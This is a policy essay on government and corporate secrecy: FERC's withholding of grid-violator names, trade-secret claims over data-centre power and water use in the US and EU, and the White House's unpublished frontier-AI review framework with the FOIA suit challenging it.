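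In a January 2015 report, the Energy Department's inspector general, who also oversees FERC, found that FERC staff had shared analyses of the grid's weak points without ensuring that anyone had properly assessed their sensitivity. Department experts had already concluded that staff should have classified at least one presentation when they created it. Trade associations later reminded FERC that Congress had written the FAST Act's protections after a disclosure by a former commissioner that many people considered improper. The Act requires sanctions for officials who knowingly disclose CEII without authority.

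The leak is good evidence that such information exists and that FERC had handled it carelessly. It is much weaker evidence for withholding more of companies' filings from the public, because the information came from inside the agency, not from a FOIA request or a badly redacted filing. If some of the material should have been classified, CEII was the wrong label for it, because the Act's definition excludes classified information.

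### The names of companies that broke the rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the electricity industry funds, writes and enforces standards for the grid under FERC's supervision. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover cybersecurity and the physical security of important equipment. When a company breaks one of these standards, NERC can impose a penalty and file a notice of it with FERC, which may review the penalty or let it stand.

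According to *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025), NERC stopped naming the companies in these notices in July 2010. The public versions described the violation but called the company an "Unidentified Registered Entity". Mabee, a grid security campaigner who had spent two decades handling FOIA requests for the federal government, asked FERC for the names. In one January 2019 request, he sought the identities behind 1,384 entries in 190 case files.

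NRECA (2019), which represents rural electricity cooperatives, and other trade associations immediately objected that Mabee's explanation seemed to ask only for names, while the request covered the full notices. The objection was fair because a full notice can describe a company's systems and how they failed. Mabee later agreed to accept just the company's name and the case number, added to the first page of the version that was already public.

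In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise in a joint white paper. NERC would publish each violator's name, the standard violated and the penalty amount, and keep everything else confidential. Readers would have learned which companies had broken the rules, but less about each violation than the redacted notices of the time disclosed.

The staffs received 77 sets of comments and changed their minds. Morgan Lewis' *FERC and NERC Staff Change Course on Disclosure of CIP Violators* (2020) attributes the reversal to "significant pushback from the regulated community". Under the second white paper, of September 2020, FERC would treat each entire filing about a cybersecurity violation as CEII and refuse FOIA requests for it. NERC would stop posting redacted versions. The public thus lost the descriptions it had been getting for a decade, as well as the prospect of seeing the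 names.

### The case for secrecy, and the critics' answers

Supporters of secrecy argue first that naming a violator would help attackers choose a target. The 2019 paper had already conceded that publishing names "may result in increased hacker activity", such as scanning companies' networks and sending their staff deceptive emails. According to LexBlog, this concession contradicts the paper's recommendation to publish. But a regulator can reasonably accept a small increase in risk for the sake of accountability if it explains the choice.

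Mabee answers that attackers already have more useful information. NERC's website lists all 1,744 companies and other bodies registered under its standards and what each does for the grid, and many of their own websites show where their facilities are. This is a good answer to the idea that a name by itself is dangerous, but it doesn't fully address the concern. The registry shows which companies are important but not which have been careless, and knowing about a recent violation might help an attacker decide where to try first.

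Mabee also argues that if the companies had fixed every violation he asked about, as NERC had told FERC, naming them endangers nobody. If naming them is still dangerous, he says, NERC and FERC have misled the public about the repairs. A third possibility is that a company fixed the particular fault but remained badly run. This becomes less plausible with time, though, and most of the violations were more than ten years old by January 2025. An attacker would learn very little from, for example, a lapse in staff training in 2010.

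Supporters of secrecy also argue that redaction cannot solve the problem, because an attacker can combine harmless details from different places. In a June 2020 decision on one of Mabee's appeals, FERC warned that publishing a company's name with the standard and requirement it had broken could cause harm. The concern is reasonable, especially about publishing names next to the old, fairly detailed notices, but it does not justify withholding everything. The staffs could have published names with less detail, as they proposed in 2019, or kept publishing details without names. The FAST Act directs officials to separate protected information from the rest, and FERC had accepted in Order 833 that a properly redacted public version does this.

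The staffs also relied on their legal authority to withhold the filings. Mabee replies that names are not CEII under Order 833, and that FERC confirmed this in 2018 when it turned down the trade associations' request to reconsider. This overstates the passage, which concerns the names of facilities, not the link between a company and a violation, and allows exceptions for names that are not public. Mabee also points out that another FERC regulation requires a notice of penalty to include the company's name, but the same regulation keeps the outcome of a case non-public if disclosure would jeopardise grid security.

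Critics have a stronger argument based on FERC's 2016 refusal to presume that compliance information was CEII. A staff paper cannot amend a regulation, and designating every cybersecurity filing in full looks very much like the presumption that FERC rejected. FERC might answer that the new policy covers only cybersecurity, where the danger is greater than for compliance information in general. It would still need to explain why no sentence in any of these filings is safe to publish.

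The 2020 paper's least convincing claim is that disclosure serves no statutory purpose because the public has no role in enforcing the standards. NERC and FERC do impose the penalties, but the law does not require people to have a role in a government decision before they can see records of it. FOIA exists partly so that people can judge how well officials enforce the law, which they cannot do without knowing who broke it and whether the same company keeps breaking it.

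Customers have a financial interest too. Mabee says that in at least several cases companies asked to recover the cost of their penalties through electricity bills, without their customers knowing. He also argues that private settlements give a company little reason to do more than the minimum. But publicity could make some companies slower to report their own mistakes. The regulators could reduce that risk by giving lower penalties to companies that report themselves.

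The public still gets some information about the industry as a whole, because FERC staff publish lessons from their cybersecurity audits, including those of 2026. These reports help other companies avoid common mistakes, but people cannot learn from them whether their own electricity supplier made those mistakes.

### Mabee v. FERC

Mabee sued FERC in federal district court in Washington, D.C., in 2019. By January 2025, FERC had given him 141 names, or about 9% of those it had ruled on, and refused 1,349.

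FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) relies on two FOIA exemptions and a declaration by FERC's witness, Barry Kuehnle. FERC argues that the names are CEII and so fall under Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute shields. It also argues that they fall under Exemption 7(F) because releasing them could endanger someone's life or physical safety. Courts have accepted Exemption 7(F) for maps showing where water would go if a dam failed, and for the identities of chemical plants that the government had ranked by risk or removed from its ranking. The chemical plants are the better precedent for FERC because that dispute was also about identities. But the government ranked those plants by how dangerous they were, whereas a notice of penalty records a violation that the company has since fixed.

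Mabee's best evidence is a pair of similar cases that FERC treated differently. NERC filed both penalties on July 6, 2010, and FERC let both stand on the same day that August. Both companies had broken the same standard, on training and screening people with access to important computer systems, and NERC reported that both had fixed the problem. FERC gave Mabee the first company's name in September 2019 but refused to give him the second in January 2021.

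The company that FERC named had been slow to cancel access for employees who had left or changed jobs. The other company had to improve its training records and its proof that it had checked employees' backgrounds. If anything, the named company's lapse sounds more useful to an attacker. The most obvious explanation for the refusal is that FERC's policy had changed between the two decisions, although FERC could argue that the earlier release was the mistake.

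Mabee argues that Exemption 3 applies only where a statute leaves officials no discretion or sets particular criteria for withholding, and that FERC's inconsistent decisions show the CEII law does neither.

That argument is weak, because a statute can set criteria and still require judgement in applying them, and Congress expressly exempted CEII from FOIA. Mabee has a stronger argument that the names are not CEII in the first place. He says the record contains no sign that FERC ever designated them, or that NERC asked for renewal after five years. FERC's rules let it treat the names as non-public until someone asks for them and then decide whether to designate them, but it is odd to designate a name for the first time a decade after the event.

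The court had not ruled on either side's request for judgment when Mabee filed his declaration in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), updated in July 2026, does not list the CEII law, which is weak evidence that no court had accepted that law under Exemption 3 by then. Its absence does not show whether Mabee's case had been decided, or who won, because the list also leaves out laws that courts have rejected or never considered, and FERC could win on Exemption 7(F) alone.

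### Abuse or caution?

The label was most clearly misused when FERC withheld the names of companies that had broken NERC's standard for keeping vegetation away from power lines, which can start fires or fail when they touch branches. Mabee lists four such case files, in which FERC apparently withheld the names because the same notices also dealt with cybersecurity. Knowing that a company failed to trim its trees doesn't help hackers, and NERC could have filed the two kinds of violation separately and named the company in the vegetation filing. Mabee also mentions the Californian utility PG&E, which pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter over a 2018 wildfire. That case shows why the standard matters, but it isn't evidence that secrecy contributed to the fire.

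The decision to stop posting redacted notices also went too far. The staffs had evidence that names might attract attackers, but that is a reason to remove the names, which NERC had already done.

Other decisions look like ordinary caution. FERC had good reason to protect the list of critical substations and the location of spare transformers, and it would be right to withhold a company's name while a serious weakness remained unfixed. The companies that applied pressure before the 2020 reversal had an obvious interest in avoiding embarrassment, but they also knew their own systems and would have been the victims of an attack, so their pressure does not prove bad faith.

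The main factual dispute is whether knowing about an old violation still helps an attacker once the company has fixed it. Mabee submitted declarations from three cybersecurity experts and a specialist in infrastructure security, who rejected FERC's view that it does, and FERC has its own witness. A regulator could get better evidence by checking whether the companies it had already named, including the 141 in Mabee's case, were attacked more often afterwards than similar companies it had not named. Until someone does this, both sides are partly guessing, and the age of the violations favours disclosure.

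### Naming AI developers that break safety rules

A regulator of frontier AI will face a similar choice when it fines a developer for breaking a safety rule, such as one on protecting model weights. Publishing the details before the developer has fixed the weakness could help someone steal the weights, but permanently withholding the developer's name would deprive customers, investors and legislators of information they need. The 2019 proposal suits this case well, with one addition: the regulator would publish the name, the rule and the penalty once the weakness was fixed, or after a set period unless it could justify a further delay.

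Electricity differs from frontier AI in several ways, most of which strengthen the case for naming AI developers. An attacker choosing among 1,744 registered electricity companies might find a list of the careless ones useful. There are only about five frontier developers, and every capable attacker already knows who they are. With so few, a report that an unnamed developer had lost control of a model would also cast suspicion on the innocent ones.

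Many breaches of AI rules also do not involve defences against attackers. A developer might publish its safety framework late, miss the deadline for reporting an incident or make a false statement about a test, and naming the developer would not help a hacker. NERC's cybersecurity standards, by contrast, deal almost entirely with weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, so for most violations it is at least plausible that naming the violator would be dangerous.

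AI customers can also do more with the information. A household usually cannot choose its transmission company, but a business can often switch to another AI model or demand better terms from its supplier. Publicity should therefore put more pressure on an AI developer than on a transmission company.

Electricity regulators have an easier job in one respect, because a company can replace a damaged transformer, even if it takes a year, but nobody can recall stolen model weights once copies have spread. A weakness that could lead to the theft of weights might therefore justify delaying disclosure for longer than a gap in a utility's training records would. It would not justify withholding the developer's name after the weakness is fixed. Under *Argus Leader*, an agency could probably protect the technical details as confidential commercial information without a security label.

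California can so far publicly name developers that violate SB 53, because the law relies on the Attorney General to seek penalties, and a lawsuit would normally identify the developer. If the state instead settled violations privately and published only the lessons, without names, it would repeat the arrangement that Mabee has spent years challenging.

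## Data-centre power and water use claimed as trade secrets

Electricity companies also keep secrets for AI developers. The power a data centre can draw limits the computing its owner can do, so a rival that knows that figure can estimate how large a model the owner could train. Developers, and the utilities and cities that serve them, have claimed secrecy for power use, the terms of power contracts and the water that cools the chips. People who live nearby want much of the same information because they may have to pay for new power lines or share the water.

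### Estimating training compute from power

Suppose a rival learns that a site can draw 100 megawatts. It assumes that each AI chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Dividing 100 megawatts by 1.4 kilowatts gives about 71,400 chips.
2. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves perhaps 40% of that, because it spends time waiting for data. The whole site therefore performs about 2.86 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
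3. Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds, so the site could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time.

This is more than twice California's legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations and 22 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Someone who knows the size of a model and the amount of training data can estimate its training compute without the power figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

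Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters on 4 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is also above California's threshold.

The two results differ because the power figure gives the most computation the site could do in 90 days, while the formula gives the computation one model needed. The site could train this model in about 49 days and then do other work, or it might spend all 90 days answering customers' questions. A rival could also underestimate the computation used in training, because newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity and a developer can spread one training run over several sites.

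Electricity records are more useful for ruling out a large training run than for proving one. On the same assumptions, 10²⁶ operations take about 97 million kilowatt-hours. A site that used less than that in a year could not have completed such a run by itself in that year. The records would give California an inexpensive way to check a developer's claim that it is below the threshold, since SB 53 does not require developers to report the compute figure.

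How much a rival learns depends partly on how detailed the figures are. An annual total lets it estimate roughly how much computing a company did. Hourly readings might reveal when a training run started, paused and finished, which could hint at when the next model will be ready. Companies therefore have a much stronger commercial case for keeping hourly readings secret than for withholding last year's total.

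### What outsiders can already see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings, the substations and much of the cooling equipment. Permits for backup generators often list how many there are and how much power each can produce. If a permit lists 50 generators of 3 megawatts each, the site probably needs somewhat less than 150 megawatts, since some will be spares. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes estimates of the power capacity of the largest AI data centres, based on satellite images, permits and company announcements.

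Sometimes a site's power capacity is already public. *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (Allnutt, 2026) gives the capacity of Google's planned site in Van Buren Township as 1 gigawatt. On the assumptions above, a site of that size could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, and a rival can calculate this without seeing any of the power contract.

A claim that a large site's total power capacity is a trade secret will often fail, because others can work the figure out by proper means. Developers have a better argument about actual power use, because satellite images don't show how hard the chips are working and are only a rough guide to which chips are inside. Satellite images don't show water use either, but that figure has less commercial value, as Google's experience in Oregon suggests.

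### Google's water in The Dalles

Google has data centres in The Dalles, a small city in northern Oregon. On September 24, 2021, *The Oregonian* asked the city how much water it had supplied in 2020 to Design LLC, Google's local subsidiary, according to the agreement in *City of The Dalles v. Advance Local Media Settlement and dismissal* (2022). The city refused to disclose the annual figure, saying it was a trade secret.

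The newspaper asked the county's district attorney to review the refusal. The district attorney concluded that the city had not shown the figure to be a trade secret and ordered the city to release it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *City of The Dalles v. Rogoway*. The city then sued the newspaper and its reporter, Mike Rogoway, to prevent the release. *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022) reports that Google paid more than $100,000 toward the lawsuit.

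The Dalles settled the lawsuit in December 2022, after 13 months, and agreed to release ten years of Google's water-use figures and to keep releasing them in future years (The Astorian's *The Dalles settles public records lawsuit over Google’s data centers*). Google's sites used 233.3 million gallons in 2019, 279.8 million in 2020 and 355.1 million in 2021, an increase of 52% in two years. By 2021 they accounted for more than a quarter of the city's water use.

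Google said it worried that competitors would learn how it cooled its servers. According to KNKX (2022), Mayor Richard Mays said the city dropped the case because Google had changed its position and agreed to the release. This suggests that the city had been defending Google's judgement about secrecy and had little view of its own.

The worry had some basis, but a rival could learn very little about cooling from the annual total. In 2021 Google's sites used about 1.34 billion litres of water. Their average computing load would have been about 153 megawatts if they evaporated one litre for every kilowatt-hour their computers used, or about 307 megawatts if they evaporated half a litre. A rival with only the water figure could not tell which was right. One that also knew the electricity figure could calculate Google's water use per kilowatt-hour, but would still not know how the equipment worked.

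No commercial harm from the release has come to light, although a rival that had learned something useful would be unlikely to announce it. After the settlement, a Google spokesperson said the company would no longer claim trade secrecy for the water use of individual data centres anywhere in the United States, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. This is better evidence that disclosure does little harm, because Google would hardly have made that concession if it expected to lose a real advantage at every site.

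No court decided whether the figure was a trade secret, so the case sets no precedent. Another city could make the same claim for another company, and residents would again need a newspaper with a lawyer, and more than a year, to learn how much of their water one customer was using.

### Sealed electricity contracts

Power contracts contain prices and other negotiated terms, so the companies have a better reason to keep parts of them secret. But the utility's other customers may have to pay if the terms are bad. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on equipment for a data centre, and the contract guarantees repayment of only $300 million. If the data centre's owner leaves early, the utility may try to recover the other $200 million from its remaining customers, which would be $100 each if there are two million of them.

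In October 2025, the Michigan electricity company DTE asked the state's utility commission to approve contracts for a 1.4-gigawatt data centre in Saline Township, intended for Oracle and OpenAI. DTE heavily redacted the public copies and asked the commission to decide without a contested hearing. In such a hearing, opponents can question a utility's witnesses and can usually read confidential material under a protective order. In December, the commission approved the contracts with conditions.

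The commission has since approved DTE's contracts for Google's site in Van Buren Township too. Before that decision, Attorney General Dana Nessel warned that other customers could end up paying for infrastructure (Allnutt, *DTE wants approval for Google data center power contracts*, 2026). In October 2026, Nessel asked the commission to rehear the case, arguing that DTE's application was inadequate (The Alpena News, *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts*, 2026).

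In August 2026, Georgia's regulators approved a contract to supply OpenAI. In *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*, a press release from a clean-energy campaign group, Winckler calls the process "tumultuous and secretive" and says the commission's staff approved the contract. The group is an opponent, and its wording reflects that. Still, when the public cannot read a contract, elected commissioners should at least have to vote on it publicly.

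In October 2026, Alabama changed its general rules, which had treated data centres like any other large industrial customer. *Alabama's New Data Center Rules Still Leave Customers in the Dark* (Pillion, 2026) reports that nearly all observers thought the new rules were better, but several groups complained that customers would still know too little about the contracts between data centres and Alabama Power, the state's largest electricity company.

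The approved contracts may be fair to other customers, since commissions can examine terms that the public cannot, but those customers have to trust the commission's calculations. The utilities' best argument for secrecy is that a data-centre owner who knows what another pays will demand the same discount. That is a reason to keep the price confidential, but a much weaker reason to withhold the length of the contract, the minimum payment and the fee for leaving early, which largely determine whether other customers are protected. A commission could publish those terms without the price. It could also require utilities to offer data centres a published rate, as they do for households, so that fewer terms would be confidential.

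Even a fully public contract would not show who pays for grid upgrades. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) cites an expert's view that a local project, such as a new substation, is fairly easy to trace to a particular data centre. Upgrades to the regional grid, which may benefit many users in several states, are harder to trace. Customers who want to know whether they are subsidising a data centre therefore also need the utility's planning studies, and some technical detail in those studies may qualify as CEII.

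### Non-disclosure agreements with local officials

Secrecy often starts long before anyone signs a power contract, when a developer asks local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement before it will discuss a site. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that such agreements covered a technology company's negotiations with several local and state officials in Boyce, Louisiana, and that the project took residents by surprise. Companies have used the same tactic around the country.

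In *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, Saxena (2026) writes that developers want to protect the identity of possible tenants, the financing and the engineering designs. Each could plausibly be a secret at some stage. A landowner who learns that Google is the buyer will ask for more money, but that reason for secrecy ends once the developer has bought the land. Engineering designs could help a burglar or a saboteur, and may deserve protection for as long as the building stands.

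Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* reports that developers also argue they need these agreements to avoid breaking insider-trading rules. A large project can affect a company's share price, so officials who know about it early could trade on the information. But the rules concern information that is not public, so announcing the project would also solve the problem. The argument therefore supports only a short period of secrecy while the company prepares the announcement.

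None of these reasons applies to the total water or power a site will need. The advocacy group Public Citizen wants states to restrict the agreements, and argues in *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026) that technology companies use them because they know most Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities. That may well be one motive, but a complete ban would stop officials from hearing about projects while developers are still comparing towns. A state could instead exclude water and power use from every agreement and require each one to expire a fixed time before the council votes.

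### The EU's reporting scheme

European governments collect the figures that American residents have had to fight for, but publish very few of them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. Operators must report each site's installed computing power, water use, total energy use and the energy used by its computing equipment, among other things, to a European database every year.

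The Commission can see all the reports, and each member state can see those from its own territory. The public gets only totals for each country and for the EU. Under Article 5(5), officials must keep all information about individual sites confidential and treat it as affecting the owners' commercial interests. When someone requests a site's water figure, officials therefore presume that releasing it would do commercial harm, and the operator does not have to explain how.

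That clause came from the industry. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, compared successive versions of the text:

- **December 2023.** The Commission's draft provided for a database that would publish information in aggregated form.
- **January 2024.** Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article, which would classify all information on individual sites as confidential.
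- **March 2024.** The Commission adopted the article almost word for word.

The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. This is partly true, since it had already planned to publish only aggregated data from the database (European Commission, 2023). But the new article went further and was meant to block requests for the rest of the data.

Many data centres rent space to companies that install their own servers. DIGITALEUROPE's one serious concern, raised in its position paper (2024), was whether these tenants could safely give their data to the building's operator. If a building has only one tenant, its electricity figure is in effect the tenant's. This justifies treating some buildings differently, but not secrecy for a company that owns both its building and all the machines in it.

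Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the directive it is meant to implement, which requires member states to make operators publish information about their sites, except for trade secrets and other legally protected information. According to guidance from EUDCA, the European data-centre industry's association, public access to information about a site therefore depends on how each country has written the directive into its law.

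According to people close to the Commission, officials feared that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. But only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered 80% of the data they supplied reliable. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, says that many operators withheld some or all of the required data because they regarded it as confidential. The law had already promised them confidentiality. Reporting might have been even lower without that promise, but a fine for failing to report would probably have done more to increase it.

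Members of the European Parliament have since demanded that the Commission remove the clause, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. In September 2026 the Commission instead put forward a public label for each data centre, subject to two months of scrutiny by the Parliament and the Council. Linklaters expects the first labels by August 15, 2027 (*Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026).

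The EU's data-centre label will help buyers compare sites, but it may not help people living nearby much. In the March 2026 draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) listed A to G grades for energy and water efficiency and a broad size category, but not total energy or water use. The water grade depends on litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. A site that uses a billion kilowatt-hours a year at 0.1 litres each would get an A and consume 100 million litres, while one that uses 10 million kilowatt-hours at 1.1 litres each would get a G and consume 11 million. Under the draft, any information about a site that was not on its label would stay confidential.

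The secret part of the database could help with AI oversight. On the assumptions used earlier, a 500-kilowatt site running all year would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The reporting duty therefore covers roughly every European site that could train a model above that threshold by itself within a year, though more efficient chips would change that. The AI Office, as part of the Commission, could in principle compare a developer's compute figure with its electricity use, but it might need a separate legal basis because the Commission collects the data to rate sustainability. The reports also arrive months after the year they describe, and they do not cover training in the United States.

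### What residents and safety regulators need

The people who seek these figures want different things, and a company's reason for refusing one of them may not apply to another.

| Information | Residents and electricity customers | AI safety regulator | Harm if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual water use | Need it to plan for shortages | Has little use for it | Small |
| Annual electricity use | Need it to judge the demand on the grid | Can use it to check reported compute | Modest, and smaller after a delay |
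| Contract length, minimum payment, exit fee | Need them to see who bears the risk | Has little use for them | Some loss of bargaining power |
| Number and type of chips | Have little use for them | Needs them to estimate compute | Substantial while the site is new |
| Hourly electricity use | Have little use for it, though the grid operator needs it | Could use it to date a training run | Substantial |

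A safety regulator can do its job even if the figures it receives stay confidential. It should ask the developer directly how much training compute it uses, and check the answer against electricity records.

Confidential filing is much less useful to residents, who have to persuade a council or a commission at a public hearing. They also need the developer's forecast before their town votes on whether to admit a data centre. Annual figures on water use, such as those The Dalles now releases for Google, come too late for that vote.

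## The unpublished federal rules for reviewing AI models

The federal government has shown its framework for reviewing frontier AI models to some of the companies it affects and kept it from everyone else. That makes the framework harder to challenge than a refusal to release a data centre's water figure, because residents can at least read the law under which officials refuse.

A government needs a stronger reason to keep its rules secret than to keep secret what companies submit under them. Companies pay to produce their test results, and rivals could profit from seeing them, but nobody loses an investment when officials publish a rule. Publishing the rules also makes it easier to accept that the submissions stay secret. Most people accept that tax returns are confidential because the tax code is public and courts can check how officials apply it. If the code were secret too, outsiders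 could not tell whether the government treated similar taxpayers alike.

Some rules do stop working once everyone knows them. The US tax authority keeps secret the scoring formula that helps it choose which returns to audit, because cheats could use the formula to keep their scores just below the cut-off. That is a good reason to hide how officials look for cheating, but not to hide what people owe.

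### From the June order to the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to produce two things:

- **A classified benchmarking process.** Agencies test how capable AI models are at cyber operations and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.
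- **A voluntary framework.** Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". They also work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order calls the benchmarking process classified but does not say the same of the framework. It also says nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for AI models. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

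Within days the government showed that it had other ways to stop a release. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but as a result everyone in the world lost access to both models. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit, the government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. Some organisations that agencies had designated as trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the bureau lifted all the controls on June 30. The government has not published the partners' names or how it chose them.

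The episode affects how voluntary the framework is. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing regime, citing the Fable directive and limits that OpenAI had accepted on its own new model at the government's request. Just Security, a law and policy site, replies in effect that the order cites no statute and that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose permits without one. Both could be right. A company may agree to a request it could defeat in court, because a lawsuit takes months and the government can issue another directive in an afternoon. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions said that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

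US law restricts the enforcement of unpublished rules, but an agency has nothing to enforce under a voluntary framework. If companies feel unable to refuse, the framework can work much like a rule without being subject to the law that would normally make the government publish it.

### Who has seen the framework

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

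The next day, officials went through the framework at the White House with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define these capabilities or risks. Models under review would sit in high-security environments that log every user. Several officials would take part in the review, and no single office would run it. Officials encouraged companies to submit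 models that were nearly ready for release.

The framework exempts open models, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to these models. Developers of open models therefore already have a reason to want to read it.

### Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director

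On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns and litigates against authoritarian government, sent four federal agencies FOIA requests about the framework and GOLD EAGLE (Protect Democracy, 2026). GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate with AI companies on finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The group asked for each programme's terms, the companies involved and the legal authority. It later clarified that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

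The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy (2026) treated this as a refusal to speed up the request and appealed on August 18. By the end of August, none of the agencies had produced any records.

The group sued on September 1 and asked for an injunction requiring the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives several reasons for the urgency. Legal protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE were due to expire at the end of September, so Congress would have to decide whether to renew them. California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the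 federal ones. And each new model reviewed would be judged under rules that outsiders could not examine in time.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) sent the first records within two weeks, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

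On September 15 the two sides filed a report with the court that narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. ONCD answered for all four agencies on October 30. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its index, which describes each record without revealing it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index as follows:

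| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security, statute, deliberation and privilege (Exemptions 1, 3 and 5) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, with discussion of legal authorities | 7 pages | Deliberation and privilege (Exemption 5) |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a model, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | National security, statute and commercial confidentiality (Exemptions 1, 3 and 4) |

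The earliest message naming trusted partners is five weeks older than the finished framework, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had settled the rules for doing it. The government has not explained this. The index also lists nothing described as terms for GOLD EAGLE. Perhaps officials never wrote any down, or the search missed them.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. If the agreement covered only what the agencies would search for and when they would answer, the refusal did not break it. No court appears to have ruled on the withholdings by early December.

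### Unclassified in August, a national security secret in October

According to the October letter, disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the August official's comment about unclassified things, though there are several possible explanations.

The framework may be partly classified. It must address which models are covered, and the order treats the benchmarking behind that decision as classified. A single sentence giving the threshold could justify a security marking on the page where it appears. The official's account would then be right for most of the document and the letter's for some of it. This seems the most likely explanation, but it does not support withholding all seven pages. FOIA requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate, and the letter says that nothing can be separated.

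The official may have been speaking loosely. The comment was about "things" in general, and an unnamed official cannot declassify a document by talking to a reporter. However, officials also showed the framework to company staff that week. Officials are allowed to share classified information with people who hold security clearances, so the meeting does not prove that the document was unclassified. The government could strengthen its case by saying whether everyone who saw the document had a clearance, and how it sent the 28 messages, since officials are not allowed to put classified information in ordinary email.

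Officials may also have classified the framework after August. The 2009 executive order on classified information allows an agency to classify a document that someone has already requested, if a senior official directs it and the document is considered individually. New evidence about what AI models can do might justify classification. The same order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment, so a judge would want to know what had changed since the official spoke.

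Courts usually defer to officials about what would harm national security, but they still expect an agency to explain why it cannot release the rest of a document. A judge could also read the seven-page framework in private.

### The case for secrecy

The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its plan not to publish the rules, so its best arguments for the plan have to come from the order and the October letter.

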